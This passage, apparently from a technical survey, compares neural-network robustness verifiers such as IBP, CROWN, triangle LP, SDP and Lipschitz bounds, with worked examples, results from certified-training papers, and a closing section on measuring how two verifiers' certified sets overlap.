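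But the slope rule that guarantees containment of IBP's certified set fails to certify x₀ = 0.7, where its bound is −0.3 and the adaptive rule's is 0.1. So neither rule's certified set contains the other's. On a normally trained MNIST classifier, Lyu and colleagues found that the adaptive rule usually gave the tighter bounds.

Theorem 2 also orders some variants that need less computation. Linear bound propagation (LBP) keeps linear formulas, as CROWN does, but substitutes back through only one layer at a time. CROWN-LBP takes its hidden ranges from LBP and runs the full backward pass only for the last layer. If all of them use the tight strategy, LBP and CROWN-IBP each dominate IBP, CROWN-LBP dominates both, and CROWN dominates CROWN-LBP. The theorem does not order LBP and CROWN-IBP.

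This chain can break under the adaptive rule even between two versions of CROWN. With slope 0, a narrower range for a hidden neuron can only help, because the chord moves down and the neuron may turn out to be stable, but with the adaptive slope it can worsen the lower line. Suppose the margin is ReLU(z) + 1, and IBP puts z between −10 and 9 while CROWN puts it between −8 and 9. CROWN-IBP uses the wider range, so its slope is 0 because 9 is less than 10, and its lower bound on the margin is 1. CROWN uses slope 1 because 9 is more than 8, and its lower bound is −7.

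### Zonotopes and the triangle linear program

DeepZ describes the possible values of the neurons by a zonotope, the shape a cube takes after a linear map. It tracks how each neuron depends on the input and adds one independent error term for every unstable neuron, so the upper and lower lines must be parallel, both with the chord's slope u/(u − l). The zonotope can therefore include negative values for a ReLU's output, which is never negative. DeepZ and IBP are incomparable because, on the one-variable network, only IBP certifies x₀ = −0.2 and only DeepZ certifies x₀ = 4.

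The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines instead of choosing one. For an unstable neuron with input z, it requires the output to be at least 0, at least z, and at most the chord. These constraints enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over the range. A linear programming (LP) solver then minimizes the margin subject to the constraints of all neurons at once.

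Every pair of lines discussed so far encloses this triangle. The triangle LP therefore dominates IBP, hBox, zonotopes and CROWN with any slopes, provided that it starts from ranges at least as narrow as theirs. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) puts these methods into a common framework and shows that CROWN and its relatives are fast, greedy ways of bounding a relaxation no tighter than this LP. Other verifiers work on the dual problem, maximising a lower bound directly. Salman and colleagues prove that these verifiers can't produce tighter bounds than the LP either, even if they start from the exact ReLU rather than a relaxed one.

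For the one-variable network with x₀ between 0 and 1, the LP keeps both lower lines for A and so minimises

max(0, x) − (x₀/2)(x − x₀ + 1) + 0.4

The minimum is at x = 0, where the expression equals 0.4 − x₀(1 − x₀)/2. This is never below 0.275, so the LP certifies even the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 that IBP and CROWN both miss. CROWN would reach the same value if A's lower slope were x₀/2. This agrees with the statement in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) that α-CROWN matches the LP once its search for slopes has converged.

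| Verifier | Inputs certified at ε = 1 | Bound at x₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | below 0.4 | −0.1 |
| hBox | below 0.4; from 2 upwards | −0.1 |
| CROWN, slope 0 | below 0.4; from 1 upwards | −0.1 |
| CROWN, adaptive slope | below 0; above 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Zonotope | below about −0.45; above about 0.45 | 0.025 |
| Triangle LP | all | 0.275 |

The proviso about ranges matters in practice. Jovanović and colleagues point out that β-CROWN, which extends α-CROWN so that it can also split unstable neurons into cases, can certify more than the triangle relaxation. But in that comparison, β-CROWN also tunes the slopes used to compute the hidden neurons' ranges, while the triangle relaxation's LP keeps its ranges fixed. With the same fixed ranges and no case splits, β-CROWN cannot certify more than the LP.

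### The barrier for one neuron at a time

The strongest version of the triangle method also computes every hidden neuron's range by linear programming, solving two problems per neuron. Salman and colleagues call this version LP-ALL and ran it on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, using more than 22 years of processor time. They found that even a perfect single-neuron relaxation gained rather little over the fast methods.

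On an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.1, a greedy method failed to certify 71.34% of the test images, and LP-ALL failed on 61.59%. An exact solver with an hour per image left only 34.37% uncertified. At least 27% of the test images were therefore robust, but no verifier in the framework could certify them. The gap was much smaller on a network of the same size trained for certification by such a relaxation, where LP-ALL failed on 17.24% of the images at ε = 0.1 and the true error was 14.45%.

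The one-variable network shows the same limit if the constant in the margin is 0.1 instead of 0.4. The true minimum at x₀ = 0.5 is then 0.1, so the network is robust there. But the LP's bound is −0.025, so no choice of lines that bound each of the two neurons separately can certify this input.

Salman and colleagues name three sources of this looseness. The relaxation treats each neuron separately over its own range, so it ignores some of the correlations within a layer. Errors in the ranges for early layers widen the ranges for later ones. Each unstable neuron also makes the relaxation less precise. A method that improves on any of these may overcome the barrier.

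### Several neurons at once

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a simple case in which more joint information helps. For inputs between 0 and 1, a network can compute the larger of x₁ and x₂ as

x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The true maximum is 1. The ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, so its chord is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and the triangle's upper bound on the whole expression is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 this bound is 1.5, because the chord allows the ReLU to output 0.5. But when x₂ is 1, x₁ cannot be larger, so the ReLU must output 0. The chord doesn't capture this because it depends only on x₁ − x₂. A relaxation that also uses x₂ can add the constraint that the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x₂, which lowers the upper bound to exactly 1.

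Verifiers can add such constraints in several ways. Sosnin and Tsay describe an extended formulation, which represents the smallest convex set for a neuron as a function of all its separate inputs and needs roughly one extra variable per input. They also propose a compromise that divides the inputs into groups. A single group gives the triangle LP again, and one group per input gives the extended formulation. All of these are at least as tight as the triangle LP.

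Another approach, k-ReLU, handles up to k unstable neurons of a layer together, but this does not guarantee an improvement. The network for the maximum has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle for every k and still gives 1.5.

Mao and colleagues study an ideal version that no practical tool attains, to find the limits of such methods. For each layer, it uses the smallest convex set containing all combinations of that layer's inputs and outputs. By definition, it dominates every layer-by-layer relaxation. With one hidden layer it is exact, because the margin is then a linear function of the hidden outputs, and a linear function has the same minimum on a set as on the smallest convex set containing it. It would therefore certify the altered one-variable network that the LP fails to certify.

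A second hidden layer can destroy this exactness, as a small network of theirs shows. It has inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and its first hidden layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The rest of the network uses four more ReLUs to compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. When u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. When one of them is 0, its term is 1, so the output is again at least 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

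The input (−1, −1) gives (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex set that contains these two points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). No input produces (1, 1), but a layerwise relaxation must include it, and constraints on later layers cannot remove it. The output at (1, 1) is 0, so the relaxation's lower bound on the output is at most 0, however many neurons it relaxes jointly. If the margin is this output minus 0.5, its true minimum is 0.5, but no layerwise relaxation can certify that it is positive.

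Mao and colleagues prove that such networks exist for every input region and that the error can exceed any given number. The size of the error alone doesn't determine which inputs are certified. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 100, for example, multiplies both the error and the true margin by 100 and leaves the certified set unchanged. The error matters for certification because it can give a positive minimum margin a negative lower bound.

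Relaxing several layers together removes the problem only if the relaxation covers the whole network. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues insert, between the two halves of the example, layers that merely copy their input. With enough of these layers, no jointly relaxed block is long enough to connect the halves, and the point (1, 1) reappears. They checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The remedy is to split the input region, as complete verifiers do, until each part's image remains convex through all the layers.

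### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations keep a different kind of joint information. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start by rewriting the equation z = ReLU(s) without a maximum:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z(z − s) = 0

The last condition forces z to be either 0 or s, and the other two force it to be the larger. This encoding is still exact, but its products of variables make the problem hard. Raghunathan and colleagues replace each product with a new variable and collect these variables in a matrix. For an actual input, the matrix would have rank one, meaning that its entries are the pairwise products of a single list of numbers. The relaxation drops the rank-one condition and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite. This condition is convex, so a semidefinite programming (SDP) solver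 can handle it.

The SDP relaxation in effect replaces each number with a vector whose component along a fixed direction e is the number's value, and replaces products of numbers with dot products. It loses precision because the vectors may point away from e. According to *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), the relaxation is exact if and only if all the vectors lie along e, and it can be inexact even for networks with a single layer. But two neurons that share inputs have related vectors, so their errors cannot vary independently.

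Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two neurons, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and ask how large z₁ + z₂ can be. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the true maximum is 2. Each ReLU's input runs from −2 to 2, so the two chords add up to x₁ + 2, and the LP's upper bound is 3. In the SDP, each output is at most half the sum of its input's value and the length of its input vector. The squared lengths of the two input vectors add up to at most 4, so the lengths add up to at most 2√2. The SDP's upper bound is therefore 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The SDP would certify a margin of 2.7 − z₁ − z₂, but the LP would not.

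The gap between the LP and SDP bounds grows with the size of the network. For one hidden layer with m neurons, d inputs between −1 and 1, and random weights of +1 or −1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the LP's upper bound on the sum of the outputs is at least md/2. With high probability, the SDP's upper bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the SDP bound is tighter by a factor that grows like √d.

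The LP can also be the better of the two. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that it is tighter for a single ReLU in isolation, and a network with one input turns this into a missing certificate. Let x lie between −1 and 3, and let the margin be

0.05 + 0.75·ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

The first ReLU is active and equals x + 1. The chord of the second is 0.75(x + 1), so the terms cancel and the LP's bound is 0.05, which is the true minimum. The SDP doesn't include the chord constraint. At x = 0.5 it allows the vector for x to have length 2, so the second ReLU can output (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, while the chord would allow at most 1.125. The SDP's bound is therefore −0.075, and it fails to certify the input. The two relaxations are incomparable, but adding the chord to the SDP's constraints would make it dominate the LP.

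This is easy to miss on a single benchmark. Raghunathan and colleagues tested three networks on 1,000 MNIST pictures at ε = 0.1. Their SDP left 20%, 20% and 18% of the pictures uncertified, while the LP left 97%, 22% and 100%. But the SDP took about 25 minutes per picture, compared with 5 for the LP, so a short time limit could reverse the result. Researchers are still working out when tighter versions of the SDP become exact. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) studies one-layer networks, where proving a bound on the output amounts to proving that a certain polynomial is never negative.

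### Lipschitz bounds

The simplest of these verifiers uses only the margin m(x₀) at the test input x₀ and a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If the perturbation has length at most ρ, the margin cannot fall below m(x₀) − Kρ. A crude way to get K is to multiply together the largest factors by which the individual layers can stretch a vector. This takes little computation, but it gives one K for the entire input space and ignores which neurons are on or off near x₀.

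On the one-variable network, this product is √2 · √2 = 2. The margin is never more than 1.4, so at ε = 1 the method certifies no inputs, while the triangle LP certifies all of them. Even with the best possible constant, 1, the method would certify only the inputs above 0.6 and none of those that IBP certifies.

Lipschitz bounds can still beat the LP, most clearly when the allowed perturbations form an ℓ2 ball, which limits the Euclidean length of the change instead of each coordinate. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why linear relaxations do badly in this setting. The relaxation needs a separate range for each neuron to draw its lines, which amounts to enclosing the ball in a cube. In n dimensions, the cube's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

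For example, the margin 1.5 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) has a true minimum of 1.5 − √2, or about 0.09, on the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives √2, and the resulting bound equals the true minimum. The triangle LP uses the chords (x₁ + 1)/2 and (x₂ + 1)/2, which give a lower bound of about −0.21. So the triangle LP and the Lipschitz bound are incomparable too.

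The same thing happens on trained networks. Chiu and colleagues trained several networks to have small Lipschitz constants and tested verifiers on 200 pictures each. On a small MNIST network, the Lipschitz product certified 29% of the pictures, and an LP with the best possible hidden ranges certified 9%. On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, the Lipschitz product certified 47.5% and α-CROWN certified 2.5%. Training for a small constant favours the Lipschitz method, but a single picture that the Lipschitz method certifies and the LP misses is enough to show that the LP's certified set doesn't contain the Lipschitz method's.

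Raghunathan and colleagues compared the LP on ℓ∞ balls with a verifier that bounds the network's gradient over the entire input space. They found that neither verifier's certified set always contains the other's. On the network trained with the gradient bound, the gradient verifier left 35% of the pictures uncertified and the LP left 97%. On the network trained with the LP, the gradient verifier left 93% uncertified and the LP left 22%.

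An SDP can use the information that Lipschitz bounds rely on. For one hidden layer without added constants and a cube centred at zero, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that their SDP is never looser than the product of the layers' stretch factors. SDP-CROWN brings some of this precision to linear relaxations. It keeps the slopes of CROWN's linear bound but recomputes the constant term for the ball itself. In the example with two ReLUs, this raises the bound from −0.21 to the true minimum. Chiu and colleagues prove that the new constant is never worse for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero. For other networks and centres, they rely on measurements. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of inputs on the large CIFAR-10 network, more than any other method they ran on it. On the small MNIST network, it certified 32.5%, less than the 36% that β-CROWN certified using case splits.

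## How architecture and training decide which verifier succeeds

When neither of two verifiers is proven to certify every input the other does, which one certifies more depends on the network. IBP certified far more images than CROWN on the IBP-trained MNIST network mentioned earlier, but CROWN usually certifies more on normally trained networks.

The function that a network computes does not settle the matter either, because the same function can come from different weights. We can also write the margin of the one-variable network as

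m(x) = 1.4 − ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(−x)

This is still 0.4 for x below 0, rises to 1.4 at x = 1 and stays there, so the robust inputs are the same as before. But the neurons are now inactive on the right and active on the left. With ε = 1, both are inactive around x₀ = 4, and IBP's bound rises from −0.6 to the exact value of 1.4. Around x₀ = −3, both are active, and IBP's bound falls from 0.4 to −1.6.

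| Verifier (ε = 1) | Certifies with the original weights | Certifies with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | below 0.4 | above 0.6 |
| CROWN, adaptive slope | below 0; above 0.6 | 0 and below; above 0.6 |

CROWN's certified set barely changes, while IBP's moves to the other side. With the original weights, neither verifier's certified set contains the other's. With the new weights, CROWN certifies every input that IBP certifies. If most of the data lay above 1, training that rewards good IBP bounds would favour the new weights.

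### Dead neurons and the choice of lines

Every verifier discussed so far that computes ranges represents a dead neuron exactly, so these verifiers can differ only in how they treat active and unstable neurons. They therefore have less room to differ when more neurons are dead.

Training against IBP bounds produces dead neurons. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traces this to the widths of the intervals. At the start of training, a layer with n inputs per neuron multiplies the average width by (n/2)·E|w|, where E|w| is the average absolute weight. Under Xavier initialisation, a common way to draw the starting weights, this factor is √n/4, or about 45 when n is 32,768. Training has to shrink these widths, and dead neurons help because they pass on intervals of width zero. Shi and colleagues found more dead neurons when the radius grew quickly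 during training, and fewer when every layer had batch normalisation, which shifts the ranges back towards zero. The number of dead neurons therefore depends on the details of the training recipe as well as on using IBP.

Lyu and colleagues counted neuron states on both kinds of network. In an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, most neurons were dead. In a normally trained network, more than 95% were unstable, and linear relaxations gave bounds that were orders of magnitude tighter than IBP's. (A figure of about 1% unstable neurons also circulates, but it comes from work on certified training, and any such count depends on the radius and on the bounds used to make it.)

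They then tested a large convolutional network they had trained with IBP at ε = 8.8/255. The table gives its verified error (the share of pictures not certified) at 8/255 and the average lower bound on the margins. Only the tight strategy, which uses a lower slope of 0 for unstable neurons, guarantees bounds no looser than IBP's.

| Method | Verified error, adaptive slope | Verified error, tight strategy | Mean bound, adaptive slope | Mean bound, tight strategy |
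|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10% | 70.10% | 2.125 | 2.125 |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | 70.01% | −12.0 | 2.152 |
| LBP | 100% | 70.05% | about −246,000 | 2.128 |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | 69.98% | about −152,000 | 2.152 |

The errors probably cover the full test set of 10,000 images, because a figure such as 99.99% requires at least several thousand. The 100 test images mentioned in the caption may apply only to the mean bounds.

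With the adaptive slope, CROWN-IBP scores more than 15 percentage points below IBP, and LBP and CROWN-LBP certify almost nothing. IBP training adjusted the weights for constant lines, so lower lines of slope 1 work badly here. CROWN-IBP uses these lines only in the last pass, but LBP and CROWN-LBP also use them to compute the hidden ranges, and the errors grow from layer to layer.

With the tight strategy, the best linear method gains 0.12 percentage points over IBP, or 12 images if the full test set was used. On this network, linear relaxations therefore look far worse than intervals with the default CROWN-IBP, and hardly worth running with the tight strategy.

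The comparison leaves out full CROWN because the network is too large. Full CROWN stores a matrix for every pair of layers, and Lyu and colleagues needed more than 12 GB of memory for one image even on a small four-layer convolutional network. On the large network, an image took about half an hour on an ordinary processor.

Linear relaxations can help more when neurons cannot die. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number, here 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. On an IBP-trained network with this activation, CROWN-LBP with the tight strategy lowered the verified error at 2/255 from 52.02% to 47.26%. At 8/255 it lowered the error only from 69.05% to 68.45%, so the gain also depends on the radius. Lyu and colleagues also designed ParamRamp, an activation that is a leaky ReLU up to a learned point and flattens out beyond it, so a neuron can become insensitive to perturbations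 at a high output as well as near 0. Networks with ParamRamp had lower verified errors than ReLU networks in almost all of their settings.

### Propagation tightness

Dead neurons explain only part of IBP's precision, because IBP can also be exact for active neurons if their contributions don't cancel. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) define a measure of this precision called propagation tightness. It is the radius of the smallest box that contains a network's outputs, divided by the radius of IBP's box. The ratio is 1 when IBP's box is as small as possible and near 0 when it is far too wide.

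For a network of two linear layers W₁ and W₂ without ReLUs, the two radii are

smallest box: |W₂W₁| ε

IBP's box: |W₂| |W₁| ε

where the bars replace every entry by its absolute value and ε stands for a vector with ε in each coordinate. The smallest box multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so that paths of opposite sign through the network cancel. IBP takes absolute values first. For a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues delete the neurons that are off at the test input and apply the same formulas to what is left. This gives the tightness for very small balls. On a small MNIST network it differed from the exact tightness by at most 0.5% up to ε = 0.05, and by 2.2% at 0.1.

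Tightness reaches both extremes in the original one-variable network. At x₀ = 0.5, only neuron A is on, so nothing can cancel and the tightness is 1. At x₀ = 4, the two paths have weights 1 and −1, so they cancel and the true margin is constant near that input. IBP's interval still has radius 2ε, so the tightness is 0.

For a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact on every box if and only if, for each input-output pair, all paths with nonzero weight have the same sign. If such a network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in its product matrix are free, or 19 of 100 for d = 10. Mao and colleagues attribute the loss of ordinary accuracy in IBP-trained networks to this restriction, because a network that IBP can bound well has less freedom to fit the data.

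**Width and depth.** With random starting weights, the tightness of two linear layers falls roughly as √(π/(2d)), where d is now the width of the hidden layer, because a sum of d random terms of either sign grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. At a width of 500, the tightness is about 0.056. Depth can reduce it faster, since each further pair of layers can multiply the tightness by a similar factor. For six layers of width 500, Mao and colleagues prove an upper bound of 0.056³, which is less than 0.0002.

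Training changes these numbers, but wider networks keep their advantage. Among networks of 3 to 13 layers trained with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP-certified accuracy on the training set peaked at 7 layers and then fell. Widening the 7-layer network instead, up to 16 times, kept raising the accuracy, though by less and less. On test data, extra width improved certified accuracy in all settings but one, mostly by less than one point. The exception, which contradicts the paper's claim of improvement in all settings, was IBP training at 8/255, where doubling the width lowered certified accuracy from 34.17% to 33.98%.

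The next table shows how much more the training method matters. All the networks have the same four-layer architecture. PGD is ordinary adversarial training. COLT is a certified training method that uses no IBP bounds, and IBP-R adds them only as a weak penalty. SABR computes IBP bounds for a small box inside the ball, placed where an attack finds the highest loss. The complete verifier MN-BAB produced the certified accuracies for SABR and IBP, and those for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

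| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | – | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At 8/255, IBP is nearly exact on the networks with the highest certified accuracy, so a verifier that uses more computation can improve on it only slightly. At 2/255, the IBP-R network has the highest certified accuracy in the column, but its tightness of 0.033 means that IBP's boxes are about 30 times too wide even for tiny balls. Only a much stronger verifier can show how robust such a network is. A ranking of verifiers measured at one radius may therefore not hold at another, even for the same architecture and dataset.

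### Training with tighter relaxations

For years, experiments suggested that training a network with tighter bounds tends to lower its certified accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training, since one might expect tighter bounds to help. They trained the same convolutional MNIST network with each of five relaxations, then certified each result at ε = 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it, which is usually the best choice for certification. The tightness in this table is the area under the curve described earlier, measured on one normally trained network.

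| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Over six combinations of dataset and architecture, a tighter relaxation beat IBP only once, when CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% against 40.4% on pictures of clothing.

Comparing hBox with IBP shows that the problem is in the optimisation. hBox dominates IBP, so if training always found the best possible weights, training with hBox would never give lower certified accuracy than training with IBP. Its certified accuracy was three points lower, so gradient descent must have found worse weights. Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes, discontinuity and sensitivity.

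A bound is discontinuous if a tiny change in a weight can make it jump. Suppose the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and a learned weight w. The neuron's input then ranges from w − 1 to w + 1. If w is slightly below 0, the negative part of this range is longer, so the adaptive rule sets the slope to 0 and the lower bound on the output is 1. If w is slightly above 0, the rule sets the slope to 1 and the bound is w, which is almost 0. Just below w = 0, the bound's gradient is zero, so it doesn't indicate the drop. hBox's bounds also jump when a neuron changes from unstable to active, but those of IBP and DeepZ are continuous.

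Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by a multiple δ of the gradient and ask how the bound depends on δ. For IBP and hBox, the bound is piecewise linear in δ. For DeepZ and CROWN, each chord has slope u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on δ, and later layers combine these fractions. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a function can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck, but the degree is a worst case and doesn't show how rugged the function is in practice.

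Each of the four tighter relaxations has at least one of these defects, and IBP has neither. This fits the results but is weak evidence, since the relaxations differ in other ways too. A more direct experiment by Jovanović and colleagues supports the role of discontinuity. They loosened IBP by widening every range before a ReLU by 2 on each side, and training gave 73.4% certified accuracy. They then widened the ranges by varying amounts of up to 2 instead, which makes the bounds strictly tighter but also makes them jump. With few jumps, accuracy rose to 78.3%. As the jumps became more frequent at similar tightness, it fell to 68.0%, then 24.9%, and finally 11.3%, about what a network gets by always answering "1". Tightness therefore helps training as long as the jumps are rare. They have no equally clean test for sensitivity. They also tried to repair existing relaxations, but removing one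 defect often made another worse, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

Later work changed the optimisation but kept the same relaxations. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the training loss at the current weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to the weights. Averaging turns jumps in the loss into slopes and flattens small local optima. The noise must be neither too small nor too large. On one small network, a standard deviation of 0.000001 left a bad local optimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared too.

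With ordinary gradients, training with IBP gave 91.23% certified accuracy and training with DeepPoly gave 90.04%. With the faster smoothing method, DeepPoly rose to 91.88% and IBP fell to 90.46%, so the method with tighter bounds now did better. This is good evidence that the shape of the loss caused much of the paradox. But the gain over ordinary IBP training is only 0.65 points here, and each training step still has to compute DeepPoly's bounds, which take more computation than IBP's.

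Most researchers instead train with a mix of IBP bounds and adversarial examples. Melis and colleagues (2026) combine a loss from IBP bounds with one that makes the network's outputs on adversarial examples resemble those of an adversarially trained teacher. They still describe training with tighter relaxations as consistently worse than IBP, which overlooks the smoothing results. Mixed losses usually put less weight on the IBP bounds than pure IBP training does. SABR's figures at 2/255 suggest that this raises certified accuracy, but that IBP alone can no longer verify it.

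### Recurrent networks: when boxes keep up

The networks so far process an input once, from the first layer to the last. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as the words of a text, and updates a state h at every step:

h_t = T h_{t−1} + u_t

Here u_t comes from the current word, and the matrix T determines how the old state carries over. Bounds on the state pass through the same update thousands of times, so even a small loss of precision at each step can make them too loose to be useful. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) show that whether this happens depends on whether the shape of the bounds suits T.

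If T is diagonal with nonnegative entries, each coordinate of the state evolves separately. Multiplying an interval by a nonnegative number and shifting it gives exactly another interval, so repeated updates add no error of their own to the boxes. This holds for Mamba, a language model architecture, and for two related designs, S4D with real entries and minGRU. IBP can still lose precision within a step, when it computes the ranges of T and u_t from the words. Xie and Alanwar found that in normally trained models of this kind, IBP's loss of margin was hundreds to more than 100,000 times the true first-order change. But this factor hardly grew when they lengthened the preceding text from 256 to 4,096 words.

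A matrix that rotates the state behaves differently. Their example has two coordinates, starts at h₀ = 0, and uses

T = 0.6 · [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], u_t = (½, ½) · x_t, with x_t between −ε and ε

The matrix rotates the state by 45° and multiplies its length by 0.6√2 ≈ 0.849. Old perturbations therefore fade, and the state always stays within about 4.67ε of the origin.

IBP replaces the entries of T by their absolute values. If both coordinates have radius r, the next radius is 0.6r + 0.6r + ε/2 = 1.2r + ε/2. Starting from 0, this gives 0.5ε, 1.1ε, 1.82ε and in general

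r_t = 2.5 ε (1.2^t − 1)

After 10 steps the radius is about 13ε, and after 50 steps it is about 22,700ε. The error is already visible at step 2, where the first perturbation reaches the second coordinate along two paths whose weights, −0.3 and 0.3, cancel. The true radius of that coordinate is 0.5ε, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets 1.1ε.

Rotation leaves a disk around the origin unchanged. If the state lies in such a disk of radius ρ, the next state lies in one of radius 0.849ρ + 0.707ε, where 0.707 is the length of the vector (½, ½). The radii are 0.71ε, 1.31ε, 1.82ε and so on, never exceeding 4.67ε.

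However, disks are not better at every step. After two steps, the box gives the first coordinate a radius of 1.1ε, while the disk gives it 1.31ε. If the margin is that coordinate plus 1.2ε, only the box certifies it. After ten steps, if the margin is the coordinate plus 5ε, only the disk certifies it. So boxes and disks are incomparable, but disks give tighter bounds over a long sequence.

Xie and Alanwar confirmed this on two trained models whose states rotate, using film reviews preceded by neutral text. With boxes, the bounds overflowed on almost every review once the neutral text reached 1,024 words. With disks and the same weights, they certified 89% and 93.5% of the reviews even as the length of the neutral text went to infinity, though only for extremely small perturbations (ε = 10⁻⁸).

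Their appendix compares boxes with CROWN on normally trained models. They perturbed the numerical representation of a single word some distance before the end of the text and searched for the largest radius each verifier could certify. The table shows medians over 20 reviews for the GRU and 10 for the others. The GRU is an older design in which the state also controls its own update.

| Model | Box, distance 1 | CROWN, distance 1 | Box, distance 64 | CROWN, distance 64 |
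|---|---|---|---|---|
| minGRU-type (nonnegative diagonal) | 0.00087 | 0.042 | 0.00070 | 0.042 |
| S4D-type (nonnegative diagonal) | 0.0025 | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.066 |
| Rotating state | 0.0019 | 0.042 | 3 · 10⁻¹¹ | 0.056 |
| GRU | 0.026 | 0.100 | none | 0.042 |

On the minGRU-type model, CROWN's radius was typically 44 times the box's at distance 1 and 61 times at distance 64. On the S4D-type model, the ratio fell from 20 at distance 1 to 4 at distance 64, because the box's radius grew with distance and CROWN's hardly did. So being exact over time keeps the box usable at long distances but does not make it tight. On the rotating model and the GRU, the box's radius was within a factor of about 22 of CROWN's at distance 1, but the box was useless at distance 64. Mamba has no row because CROWN's bounds on it became infinite or undefined in 39 of 40 searches.

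CROWN-IBP, which takes its hidden ranges from intervals, collapsed along with the box on the rotating model and the GRU. On the nonnegative diagonal models, it certified only 0.58 to 0.84 times the radius that the box did. Xie and Alanwar ran CROWN-IBP in a standard software package whose interval rules are looser than their own, so part of this deficit may come from the software rather than the method.

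CROWN is precise but slow. On the GRU at distance 64, one CROWN bound took 160 seconds and one box bound took a quarter of a second. On the rotating model at distance 128, the box certified nothing, the disks about 0.003 and CROWN 0.075. A disk bound on that model took a tenth of a second, and a CROWN bound took about 70 seconds.

IBP training reverses the order here too, putting IBP ahead of CROWN. Xie and Alanwar used IBP to train models of the same designs to withstand replacing any number of words with synonyms, and tested 30 short reviews. IBP certified 56.7% of the reviews and CROWN 43.3% on the minGRU-type model, compared with 60.0% and 36.7% on the S4D-type model. The looser rules in the software may again explain some of the difference. Replacing any number of words is also a much larger perturbation than changing one. On the normally trained models, where CROWN had been far ahead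 for a single word, neither verifier certified any review against synonyms.

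## Measuring the overlap and complementarity of certified sets

On the 30 film reviews in Xie and Alanwar's synonym test, IBP certified 17 and CROWN 13 for the minGRU-type model. These totals don't show whether it is worth running both verifiers. CROWN adds nothing if its 13 reviews are all among IBP's 17, but the two together certify all 30 if CROWN's 13 are exactly the reviews that IBP failed to certify.

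### Four counts and one missing number

Run two verifiers on the same network, test inputs and radius. Each input then falls into one of four groups, with counts a, b, c and d:

| | Second verifier certifies | Second verifier does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First verifier certifies** | a (both) | b (only the first) |
| **First verifier does not** | c (only the second) | d (neither) |

With n inputs in total, the two certified accuracies are p₁ = (a + b)/n and p₂ = (a + c)/n. Together with a + b + c + d = n, that makes three equations for four unknown counts, so one count remains free. The union, meaning the inputs that at least one verifier certifies, has a + b + c members, and its share of the test set can lie anywhere within these limits:

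max(p₁, p₂) ≤ (a + b + c)/n ≤ min(p₁ + p₂, 1)

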